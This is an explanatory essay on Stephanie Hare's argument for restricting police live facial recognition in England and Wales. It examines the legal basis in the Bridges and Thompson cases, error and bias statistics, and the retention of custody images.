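# Stephanie Hare on police live facial recognition and the case for restricting it

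## Stephanie Hare and the police use of live facial recognition

Live facial recognition (LFR) uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a police list in real time. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, first tried it in 2016, and South Wales Police followed in 2017. By June 2026 at least 14 forces in England and Wales had used it, though Parliament had passed no Act specifically to govern it. Stephanie Hare, a researcher, broadcaster and author from the United States who lives in Britain, has argued since 2018 that police should not scan faces in public until Parliament passes such a law. This moratorium would leave Parliament free to permit some uses.

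### From industry to independent research

Hare worked in and around the technology business for years before writing about it for the public. The biography accompanying her book *Technology is Not Neutral* (2022) says she was a consultant at Accenture and a principal director in its research arm. It also lists jobs as a strategist at Palantir, an American data-analysis company that sells to armed forces and police, and as a senior analyst at Oxford Analytica, which advises on political risk. She has a doctorate from the London School of Economics. In an interview about the book, Oversharing's *Stephanie Hare on the 'wicked problem' of technology ethics*, Hare said she began this career in 2000 and recalled that none of these companies included ethics in their training.

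Hare's view changed in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. She told Breslin and Breslin, in *Stephanie Hare* (2023), that she had not realised how deeply American technology companies were involved. Colleagues replied that business does not do politics. Hare answered that claiming neutrality is itself a political position, and this grew into the argument of the book.

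Hare told Oversharing that she left her last employer in 2017–18 for a practical reason. People who work on technology ethics inside a company sign non-disclosure agreements, and civil servants have a code that restricts what they can disclose. Either group would in effect have to blow the whistle to tell the public what they had seen. An independent researcher can speak freely but usually has less inside information. Hare's later writing on the police reflects this, drawing on parliamentary reports, a court case and official reviews, all of which readers can check.

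Her main statements on the subject are:

- 2018: an article in the *Financial Times*.
- June 2019: a talk at CogX, a London technology festival.
- August 2019: articles in the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*. In a news story from about the same time, preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks edits to published articles, Hare said that facial recognition "is nothing like CCTV".
- February 2022: the book *Technology Is Not Neutral*, which gives one of its four main chapters to facial recognition.
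- March 2024: an article in the trade magazine *Computer Weekly*, Hare's *Facial recognition endangers us all without a clear legal basis* (2024). This is her latest known statement on police use of the technology.

The remark about CCTV depends on a view of biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person. At a 2019 conference, which Adams covered in *Sacrificing Freedom in the Name of Safety*, Hare called such data "its own special case", because others can take it without a person's consent or even knowledge. She accepted that it helps police solve crimes, but she worried about the trade-off in privacy and freedom, and about how little regulation then covered newer kinds of biometric data such as the face and the voice.

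Supporters of the technology instead compare it to fingerprints and DNA, as Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, does in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The comparison holds for what police do with a match, since all three help to identify a suspect. It is weaker for collection because, although people leave fingerprints and DNA behind, police do not gather either from everyone who walks down a high street.

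### How a live deployment works

Police first choose a place and time and set out why they need the technology there. According to the government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), they must have a valid policing reason and must tell the public, for instance with signs on lampposts and posts on social media. They then build the watchlist, the set of face images that the cameras will compare with the faces of passers-by. Most are custody images, which police take of people they arrest, whether or not a court later convicts them. The list may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, and missing and vulnerable people. Cambridgeshire Police also include high-risk offenders subject to court-imposed requirements, according to McMillan's *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (2026).

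During the operation, a camera on a van or a lamppost sends live video to the software, which picks out each face and measures it. Developers train current systems on large collections of face images, from which the software learns which features best tell people apart. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* simplifies this by giving the distance between the eyes and the nose as an example of what the software measures. The software turns each face into a template, a string of numbers that stands for the face. It makes templates of the watchlist images in the same way and compares faces by comparing their templates.

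The software compares a passer-by *x* with each of the *N* images on a watchlist, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, and calculates a similarity score *s*(*x*, *w*ᵢ) for each. It issues an alert if the highest score reaches a threshold *t*. *Snapshot paper facial recognition technology*, an earlier government paper, classes this as one-to-many matching, as opposed to the one-to-one check that unlocks a phone.

The number of comparisons grows quickly. McMillan gives figures for two six-hour operations in Peterborough in May and June 2026, with watchlists of 579 and 577 people. The cameras scanned 56,534 faces. If the software compared every face with every entry, it made nearly 33 million comparisons. It produced ten alerts, and police confirmed nine of them as matches.

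The threshold has a large effect on results like these. With a higher *t*, the system produces fewer false alerts (alerts for a person who is not the one on the watchlist) but misses more wanted people. No setting eliminates both kinds of error. No statute sets the threshold, and *Police use of facial recognition* leaves the choice to the police, who must take their equality duties into account.

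An alert is a possible match that an officer has to check. The system sends officers on the street the still from the camera and the image from the watchlist. An officer decides whether they show the same person and, if so, whether to approach. What follows is an ordinary police encounter, which may not end in an arrest. The government relies heavily on this human check, which makes a wrongful arrest less likely but happens only after the scan. In Peterborough, officers had ten alerts to judge, but the software had already processed more than 56,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people the police were not looking for.

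The guide requires the system to blur the face of anyone who does not match the watchlist and to delete their biometric data immediately. Cambridgeshire Police delete images linked to an alert straight after use or within 24 hours. Police delete the watchlist when the operation is over, but the custody images used to build it remain in their databases.

### Retrospective and operator-initiated searches

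Police use facial recognition in two other ways that people often confuse with live scanning. One is retrospective facial recognition, which means searching a stored image, such as a CCTV still, against a police database after the event. Every force in England and Wales does this, and together they run thousands of searches a month. They usually search the Police National Database, a shared library of custody images. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, a trained operator looks for a match, and an investigating officer makes further checks. In one case from the guide, a man tried to attack a woman near a bus stop. Police matched footage of him to a custody image that was 14 years old and arrested him within 48 hours.

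In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone they are already dealing with and checks the picture through a phone app. The person may have refused to give their name or be unable to give it. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use the app, and the Metropolitan Police have begun a six-month trial with a small number of trained officers.

A retrospective search starts with an image from an investigation, and an operator-initiated search starts with a person in front of the officer, whereas LFR scans whoever walks past. Hare's argument therefore applies most strongly to live use, even though retrospective searches are much more widespread among police forces. Retrospective searching creates a separate privacy problem for people whose custody images are in the database.

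### From a carnival trial to cameras on lampposts

The Met first tested LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. Later trials drew outside scrutiny, including Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, published in July 2019, between Hare's CogX talk and her newspaper articles. The Met began using LFR operationally in 2020, the year Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won a legal challenge to South Wales Police's use of the technology.

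Growth was slow at first, but police sent out LFR vans 63 times in 2023 and at least 256 times in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* (2025). They scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice the total for the year before. Hare's *Computer Weekly* article appeared in March 2024, so much of the expansion came after her latest known statement, and her argument now has to hold up in quite different conditions.

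Central government drove much of what came next. After the riots of summer 2024, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised wider use of facial recognition. A year later the Home Office, the interior ministry, said it would supply ten vans to seven forces, and in January 2026 it announced 40 more. The civil-liberties group Statewatch notes in *England* (2026) that the 50 vans would be enough for every force in England and Wales to have one.

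In Croydon, south London, the Met used cameras mounted on lampposts in the town centre instead of a van between October 2025 and March 2026. Staff switched them on and watched them remotely, while officers waited nearby to make stops. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The headline of a report from the engineering institution IET, *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*, implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in total.

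The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% against the same period a year earlier, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the cameras caused. Figures from similar town centres without them would help, but the Met had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch wrote in June 2026.

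That month the Met announced plans to put cameras of the same type in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Although they are called "fixed cameras", the force mounts them on street furniture only temporarily. Liberty (2026), the civil-liberties organisation that backed Bridges, nonetheless called the plan "a major escalation" and asked the Met to pause until a law was in place. A month earlier the force had used LFR as part of policing a protest for the first time, at the "Unite the Kingdom" demonstration in London.

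The figures for different places show how much the yield varies:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest (approx.) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, lamppost cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 | SC Media |
| Met, all of London, 2025 | over 3.5 million | 1,010 | 3,500 | South East Londoner |
| Westminster, 34 deployments, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | 6,800 | Biometric Update |
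| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 | Statewatch |

The Westminster row comes from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The totals probably count scans, so a commuter who passes a camera every day would appear many times. The ratios also depend on who is on the watchlist and where the camera stands, so they are a poor guide to how well the software works, and they don't establish whether the scanning is worthwhile. An arrest every 35 minutes may be a good use of officers' time even when thousands of people walk past the camera for each arrest, but Hare's objection concerns the people who walk past.

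The figures for 2026 are patchier. Statewatch reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months, a pace of about five million a year. It reports only 44 resulting arrests, which is hard to reconcile with the Croydon total alone, so the arrest figure should be treated with caution. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, ten years after the trials began there, police used LFR to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their legal requirements.

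Counts of the forces using live facial recognition differ because they use different criteria. In February 2026 the campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), counted ten forces that owned the technology and used it regularly. The government guide of December 2025 gave a total of at least 13 that had ever used it, but did not name them all. Statewatch's list from June 2026 comes to 14 if joint entries, such as Surrey and Sussex, count as two forces each. Four of those had started within the previous six months, including Cambridgeshire, which started with vans borrowed from Bedfordshire.

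In November 2026 the Home Office announced that it would introduce a specific law on police facial recognition. It said that legal requirements already existed but were scattered across "a vast patchwork system".

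## Whether police have a clear legal basis

In her March 2024 article for *Computer Weekly*, Hare objected that the Met's use of LFR had "no clear foundation in law" and that no legal framework governed it. She warned that this exposed the police to further legal challenges at the taxpayer's expense, and one followed that May.

Hare's claim that police lack a clear legal basis could mean that they have no legal power to scan faces in public, that they have the power but no Act of Parliament names the technology, or that their rules are so loose that the scanning breaches human-rights law. She does not separate these claims, but courts have reached very different conclusions on them.

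### The power to scan and the missing statute

Police in England and Wales get many of their powers from the common law, which judges have built up case by case, rather than from Acts of Parliament. In 2019 the High Court held that these powers were enough for police to use LFR. Officers have a common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, and they may collect and keep information for that purpose. They need a statute for physically intrusive methods, such as entering a home, taking fingerprints or swabbing for DNA. In the court's view, LFR did not need a statute because it involves no physical contact.

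That ruling came in the case of Ed Bridges, who no longer disputed that police have the power when the Court of Appeal heard *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The claimants in the next big case, in 2026, also accepted that police have it. No appeal court has therefore had to decide the question, but nobody is disputing the power either.

One objection to the High Court's reasoning fits Hare's view of biometric data as a special case. The Court of Appeal observed that police can collect facial measurements on a mass scale, without force and without people's cooperation or knowledge, which they cannot do with fingerprints. The lack of physical contact removes the need for a statute, but it also allows police to scan a whole crowd. That is a reason for Parliament to legislate, though it doesn't show that police lack the power.

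Hare is right that no Act specifically governs LFR. The nearest thing is a surveillance camera code of practice, which the Home Secretary issued in 2013 under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 with Parliament's approval. Under the code, any use of facial recognition must be clearly justified and proportionate, and a human must be involved before any decision that harms someone. Police must have regard to the code, but breaking it does not in itself make them liable in court. The Data Protection Act 2018 is stricter, allowing police to process biometric data to identify people only where this is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. "No legal framework" is therefore an overstatement, because general laws, the code and each force's own policies formed one. The argument in court was about whether that framework was good enough.

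### The test "in accordance with the law"

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. The High Court held in 2019 that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the software deletes the data almost immediately.

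The test requires more than a legal power. The rules must be public, understandable, and clear enough for people to foresee in general terms when police will use the power. They must also limit officials' discretion, so that the outcome does not depend on who is in charge. The more intrusive the method, the more precise the rules must be.

The rules do not have to be in a statute. A force's published policy can count as "law" for this purpose if it sits within a wider legal framework and there is an effective way to enforce it. Judges separately assess proportionality, which is whether the benefit justifies the intrusion, so police could follow very clear rules and still intrude too much.

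### What Ed Bridges won

Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, complained about two deployments in Cardiff. On 21 December 2017 South Wales Police parked a van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street, and ran the cameras from 8am to 4pm. One watchlist contained a single suspect in a serious crime, another contained 382 people wanted on warrants, and a third contained 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The system produced ten alerts, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. Bridges said he was within about ten feet of the van and had seen no sign or other warning.

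On 27 March 2018 Bridges was protesting outside a defence exhibition when police used LFR there. The only match was a woman convicted of making a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and police took no action against her. The force had no way to check whether it had scanned Bridges on either day, but accepted for pragmatic reasons that it had recorded his image.

In September 2019 the High Court dismissed his whole claim. It held that data protection law, the camera code and the force's own policies were clear enough together, and added that the policies might improve as the trial went on. The Court of Appeal found the idea of returning to the question later "a little curious", since an interference either is or is not in accordance with the law. In August 2020 it allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

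| Bridges's complaint | Result on appeal |
|---|---|
| The rules left officers too much discretion | Won |
| The intrusion was disproportionate | Lost |
| The data protection assessment was flawed | Won |
| The High Court should have ruled on a policy document about sensitive data | Lost |
| The force had not met its equality duty | Won |

He succeeded mainly on the question of police discretion. South Wales Police had compared LFR to taking photographs or running CCTV. The judges placed it somewhere between keeping ordinary police records and retaining fingerprints and DNA, because it was new, processed sensitive data automatically, and captured images of large numbers of people in whom the police had no interest.

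Rules for such a technology had to make clear whom police could put on a watchlist and where they could place the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed for suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required", a category that could cover anyone of interest to the police. The force had little on location beyond a statement that it had tried the system at events of all types. No rule required officers to have, for example, reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be there.

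The data protection failure followed from this. The force had a legal duty to assess the risks to people's rights. The judges thought some of the criticism of its assessment was unfair, but the force had wrongly assumed that its scanning complied with Article 8, so the assessment missed the risks of giving officers so much discretion.

The equality duty requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and to take reasonable steps to find out what they don't know. Bridges argued, and the judges agreed, that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased. He did not allege that it was. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to release details of its training data, but the duty still lay with the police. Having an officer review each alert did not satisfy the duty, because people also make mistakes when they identify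 faces.

Bridges's defeat on proportionality is harder for Hare, because she is concerned with everyone who walks past. Bridges wanted the court to weigh the intrusion on everyone scanned, not only himself. The judges held that the effect on him was negligible and did not gain weight because others had experienced it too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." They did not strictly need to decide this, since they had already found that the scanning was not in accordance with the law. They also accepted that it may be right to count the effect on everyone when someone challenges a general policy, but they read Bridges's claim as a complaint about what police did to him on two particular days.

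His remaining complaint was that the High Court had declined to rule on whether the force's policy document for sensitive data complied with the 2018 Act. The appeal judges saw nothing wrong with that, because both deployments came before the Act and the force had since revised the document.

Hare correctly writes that Bridges "won". Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The Court of Appeal declared that the force's use of LFR had not been in accordance with the law, that its data protection assessment was deficient, and that it had breached its equality duty. The court's order did not ban LFR, and the judges did not call for a new statute. They left open whether the missing rules belonged in a national code or in local policies, though they thought some consistency between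 forces might be prudent.

Police could therefore fix the main defect by writing better policies, which is why *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a note by barristers at Deka Chambers, called the result "a narrow victory". The data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), said that public trust needed "a clear legal framework" and that the judgment was a useful step towards one.

### Shaun Thompson and the Met's new policy

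On 23 February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with young people in areas affected by violence, after LFR cameras near London Bridge misidentified him as his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

Holgate and Farbey (2026), the High Court judges who later heard *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, recorded that officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist. The officers still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. A copy of his passport photograph on his phone helped confirm his identity.

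Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, saw the stop, and she and Thompson began their claim in May 2024. They argued that the Met's policy put too few limits on who could be put on a watchlist and where cameras could be used. The Met had decided to review that policy in March, the month of Hare's article, and accepted that parts of it were unclear. It brought in a new policy on 11 September. The claimants then withdrew their case against the old one under a settlement that included a payment to Thompson. No court has ruled on the policy that applied when police stopped him and when Hare wrote.

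The new policy permits LFR in three situations:

- **Hotspots:** small areas with high or fast-rising crime, or where missing people are likely to be.
- **Security operations:** the protection of critical national infrastructure, or of public events where intelligence points to a likely threat.
- **Specific intelligence:** information that someone eligible for the watchlist is likely to be at a particular place.

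Crime hotspots were the central issue in the case. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred. Scores in neighbouring hexagons also count. Under the policy, an area is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Officers can base this assessment on crime data, intelligence or "operational experience". They may place cameras in the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres.

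The watchlist for a crime hotspot can include people suspected of the main types of crime committed there, anyone suspected of serious crime, and anyone wanted by the courts. It can also include some people under court orders and offenders under public-protection arrangements. For every deployment, an authorising officer must decide that using live facial recognition is proportionate.

By the hearing in January 2026, the claimants' case was that the hotspot rules let officers use LFR in almost any crowded place in London. They conceded that LFR could be lawful, and they did not argue that its use was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. Unlike Bridges, they were challenging a general policy, but they did not address how to weigh its effect on everyone scanned.

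They relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who estimated that hotspots and their surroundings covered 85% of the Met's area, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met replied that hotspots covered 25%, and the parts where it could physically put cameras 7.6%. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports. They said that even if he was right, area was the wrong measure, because a policy can be lawful when it covers most of a city or arbitrary when it covers a small part. Utley had also not looked at how crowded the places were.

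### Why the 2024 policy passed

The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They found that the rules on purpose, watchlists and location worked together to limit officers' choices. They took "operational experience" to mean the force's collective knowledge of policing London, not one officer's hunch. They rejected the claimants' argument that the guidance on proportionality merely restated the law, because it includes practical examples, such as the greater privacy people expect near a clinic or a school, and the principle that a deployment is harder to justify the more people it affects. The judges also noted that the claimants, unlike Bridges, had not named any specific missing safeguard.

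The weakest part of this reasoning is the link between the watchlist and the place. The Met's barrister accepted that people in three of the five watchlist categories for a crime hotspot need not have any connection to the area: serious suspects, people wanted by the courts and offenders under public-protection arrangements. Police can therefore use cameras in north-east London to look for someone wanted in the south-west. The judges in Bridges had expected that the choice of location would often, "perhaps always", depend on whether police had reason to believe that people on the watchlist would be there.

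The watchlists have also grown. South Wales Police used lists of 400 to 800 people at the time of Bridges, while the Met's averaged more than 15,500 in the first eight months of the new policy. Some of the Met's lists from 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same size, which suggests that it had used the same list in different places. Holgate and Farbey agreed that coincidence was unlikely, but held that this concerned how the Met applied its policy, not whether the policy was clear. That seems legally right, because a very long watchlist can comply with clear rules. Whether such a list justifies scanning a crowd is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had not raised.

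William Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, criticises this narrow framing on the legal blog Inforrm. He argues that it prevented the court from considering whether the Met's use of LFR was necessary, and left questions about discrimination and reused watchlists unanswered. The judges described the discrimination argument as "no more than faintly asserted", which Page calls a missed opportunity. He criticises the claimants more than the judges, who could decide only the case before them.

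Mark Rowley, the Met Commissioner, said the judgment confirmed that the force was "acting lawfully", according to Teddington Nub News' *Met Police wins judicial review into the use of live facial recognition*. The judges found the policy lawful but did not examine whether any particular deployment under it was justified, which counts against reading the result broadly.

The judgment also leaves a gap on permanent cameras. The judges mentioned the system in Croydon but declined to consider where such systems might lead, calling that speculation. SC Media notes that the cameras planned for the West End and Soho are temporary. The Met may therefore argue that the same policy covers them, but the judges did not decide whether it does.

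The latest known news of the case is Page's report in May 2026 that Thompson intended to appeal. The ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it.

### The meaning that survives

Hare's claim could mean three things, and after both rulings only one of them is still correct, that no specific statute covers LFR. Police do have the power to use it, at least as the law stands. The complaint that the rules are loose was correct for South Wales Police in 2020 and may well have been correct for the Met when Hare wrote, since the force accepted that its policy was unclear in places, but it is not correct for the Met's present policy. The 2026 ruling did not examine other forces' policies, and any force with rules as vague as those in Bridges would be open to the same challenge.

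The lack of a specific statute does not make LFR unlawful, and passing one would not guarantee that it was lawful. Holgate and Farbey discuss a 2010 case in which the European Court of Human Rights found that stop-and-search powers in the Terrorism Act 2000 were too loose to pass the same test, because officers could stop people on a hunch. The Met's policy passed the test even though the force wrote it itself.

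The stronger argument for a statute is that it could set limits the police have no power to change. The Met replaced its policy in 2024 without a vote in Parliament, and it could loosen the new one in the same way, as long as the result still met the human-rights test.

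## Errors, innocent people's images and the effect on protest

Whether Parliament should set limits that police cannot change depends partly on the harm that scanning does. In August 2019, in the *Washington Post*, Hare named three harms:

- Facial recognition is less accurate for people with darker skin, women and children.
- Police keep the custody images of innocent people despite a High Court ruling of 2012, so a match can force someone to prove their innocence.
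- People may be too afraid to attend a protest where police scan faces.

Hare called accuracy a technical problem that engineers may solve, but argued that a social problem would remain even if they did. Better software would not reduce all three harms. It would lead to fewer mistaken stops, but it would also give protesters who fear being recognised more reason to worry.

### The Met trials of 2018 and 2019

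When Hare wrote, the best evidence on live accuracy in Britain was a month-old University of Essex study by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray. They had observed the last six of the Met's ten trials, beginning with one in Stratford, east London, in June 2018. They sat in the control rooms, attended briefings, talked to officers on the street and followed each alert to its outcome.

The system produced 46 alerts, of which Fussey and Murray could analyse 42. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 people showed that the software had been wrong about 14 and right about eight.

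Eight of the 42 matches (19%) were confirmed as correct. The other 81% can't all be counted as errors, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers dismissed or the four who disappeared. Among the people police did check, 64% were the wrong person, which is still a high error rate.

The study also found errors that even perfect face matching would not have prevented. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones.

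### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Met's recent figures look far better. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. The force puts the false-alert rate at 0.0003%. In 2025 as a whole, the Met counted 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

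These percentages can't be set beside the Essex ones. The Met divides its errors by everyone who walked past, and the Essex researchers divided theirs by the number of alerts. If *N* is the number of faces scanned, *F* the number of false alerts and *T* the number of correct ones, then:

- errors per face = *F* / *N*
- errors per alert = *F* / (*F* + *T*)

Almost nobody who passes a camera is on the watchlist, so *N* is very large and the first figure is nearly always tiny. The second depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk by.

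The error rates per face and per alert were far apart in a trial by the British Transport Police, who cover the railways. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the force had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones. Its error rate per face was 1 / 330,000, or 0.0003%, the same as the Met's, but its error rate per alert was 100% because the only alert was false.

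The Met's 962 arrests imply at least about that many correct alerts, so at most about 1% of its alerts (10 of 972) were false. The same reasoning applies to the Croydon lamppost cameras, which produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Errors per face | Errors per alert |
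|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 0.0003% | about 1% at most |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 0.0002% | about 0.6% at most |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

One alert is too few to judge the railway system's accuracy, but the trial is better evidence on whether the scanning was worthwhile. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

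Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch objected that most of the people the Met's system flagged were not wanted for arrest. That is a fair point about how police use the technology, but it doesn't show that the system made errors. Watchlists include people under court conditions, such as sex offenders, and officers may correctly identify one, find no breach and let them go.

Both rates also leave out the wanted people whom the cameras fail to recognise. Finding out how many there are takes a controlled test.

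### Race, sex and the threshold

Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge academics to test its live facial recognition system. In Chelmsford, 188 actors walked past police vans while the cameras were running. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist and very rarely picked out the wrong person.

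The Essex system recognised men more often than women, as Hare's argument would predict. Contrary to her argument, it was also significantly more likely to identify black participants correctly than anyone else. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said that an offender passing the cameras therefore had a greater chance of being identified if they were black. Hare's first premise needs restating for this software, because the unfairness is partly that two people wanted for the same offence run different risks of arrest.

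The errors also fell disproportionately on black people, who made up a quarter of the sample but four of the six people the system misidentified. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being black, at least four of the six would be black about 4% of the time. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain the result, though six people is a very small number to draw conclusions from.

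The National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement institute, tested the same software and found a similar ordering. With the threshold set at 55 on its scale, the software correctly identified 94% of black men on the list and 86% of white men, Biometric Update reported. The laboratory did not find the differences between groups statistically significant.

The threshold may help explain the Chelmsford pattern. Police apply the same threshold to every face. If the software tends to give black faces higher similarity scores, more of their true and false matches will clear the threshold. A higher threshold may leave so few false alerts that nobody can measure a racial gap, even if the scores are still skewed.

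The length of the watchlist also matters, because each extra entry adds another person whom an innocent passer-by might resemble. In the laboratory's test, the false-alert rate fell to one in 57,000 faces with a list of 1,800 people. The Met's lists have averaged more than eight times that length.

Essex Police stopped deploying the cameras after August 2025 while it worked with the supplier on the software. It later said it had revised its procedures and was confident it could start again. Experts told Wilding and Booth that different settings could probably correct the imbalance, which supports Hare's view of accuracy as a technical problem. But the force found the imbalance only because it commissioned a test, and the Bridges ruling on the equality duty is one reason forces have to check for such imbalances.

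Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 were for black people. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what proportion of the people scanned were black. If the proportion was less than about half, and everyone scanned had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more out of ten would occur less than 5% of the time. A breakdown of the people scanned, or a controlled test with the Met's own settings, would be more useful than another year of counting so few false alerts.

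In November 2026 the Home Office proposed requiring any such technology to pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. It added that the algorithm in the vans it funds had already been independently tested.

### The officer's check

Police usually respond to worries about errors by saying that an officer checks every alert. The protection this gives has changed a lot since the trials. In the 2018 and 2019 trials, where Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", officers tried to stop people after 26 of 42 alerts, and most of those they checked were the wrong person.

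The Met's system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. The officers' checks therefore prevented wrongful arrests but still left six people to be questioned because of an error. Shaun Thompson's earlier stop shows how badly such a conversation can go.

South Wales Police report an even better record. Chief superintendent Tim Morgan told Computer Weekly that there had been no false alerts in the area for several years and that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest there.

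Six mistaken conversations in a year, in a city the size of London, is a small harm compared with ordinary stop and search. A ban on live scanning would be hard to justify with that number alone. The case for a ban has to rest on possible bias, the growth in scanning, or the social problem Hare describes.

### Alvi Choudhury and retrospective searches

The worse errors now come from retrospective searches. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He had never been to the city. Thames Valley Police had run CCTV footage through the national database, and the software matched it to his custody image.

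In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Choudhury told Wilding and Booth that the suspect looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin and no beard. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for nearly ten hours. The force apologised for the distress, denied that the arrest was unlawful and said officers had based it on their own visual assessment after the match. It had also admitted to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

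Police forces also run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month without live cameras. These use different software, an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. Research for the Home Office found that at certain settings it produced false positives for 5.5% of black faces and 4.0% of Asian faces, compared with 0.04% of white faces, a hundredth of the Asian rate. These figures are for searches of a large database, so they do not give the error rate for a live facial recognition van on a high street.

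Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. This complicates Hare's distinction. Engineers had a better version available, and the technical problem persisted because police decided against using it.

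The human check is weaker here as well. In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that some investigators did not know that search results were intelligence to follow up, not evidence. Others made too few enquiries before acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Inspectors also found users uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The Home Office says a new algorithm, which it describes as highly accurate and free of bias, will be available to forces from 2027. That may fix the scores, but investigators will still need to be taught to make enquiries such as checking an alibi.

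### Custody images of people never convicted

Police had Choudhury's picture only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, when he was a student in Portsmouth, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the photograph, and they now have another from the second wrongful arrest.

This is very close to the harm Hare described in 2019. In 2012 the High Court ruled that it was unlawful for the Met to keep unconvicted people's photographs on much the same terms as those of convicted offenders. Under the government's main response, a 2017 Home Office review, people without a conviction can ask the police to delete their image, and the police should normally agree unless they have an exceptional reason to keep it. People who do not know about the rule are unlikely to ask.

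Parliament has set the rules on taking, keeping and using DNA and fingerprints, as the Home Office acknowledged in its December 2025 consultation paper. Custody images have no equivalent scheme, although facial recognition has made an old photograph searchable in much the same way as an old fingerprint.

Adams, reporting on Hare's 2019 conference talk, wrote that police held 10 million facial images "without any legal basis". That goes too far, because the 2012 ruling did not stop police from photographing people they arrest or from keeping pictures of convicted offenders. The narrower complaint, that police keep and use images of people they never charged, has held up well. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, said in December 2024 that he was concerned about this practice. Two years later, the inspectors still found images that forces should have deleted.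 The system now searches about 19 million images.

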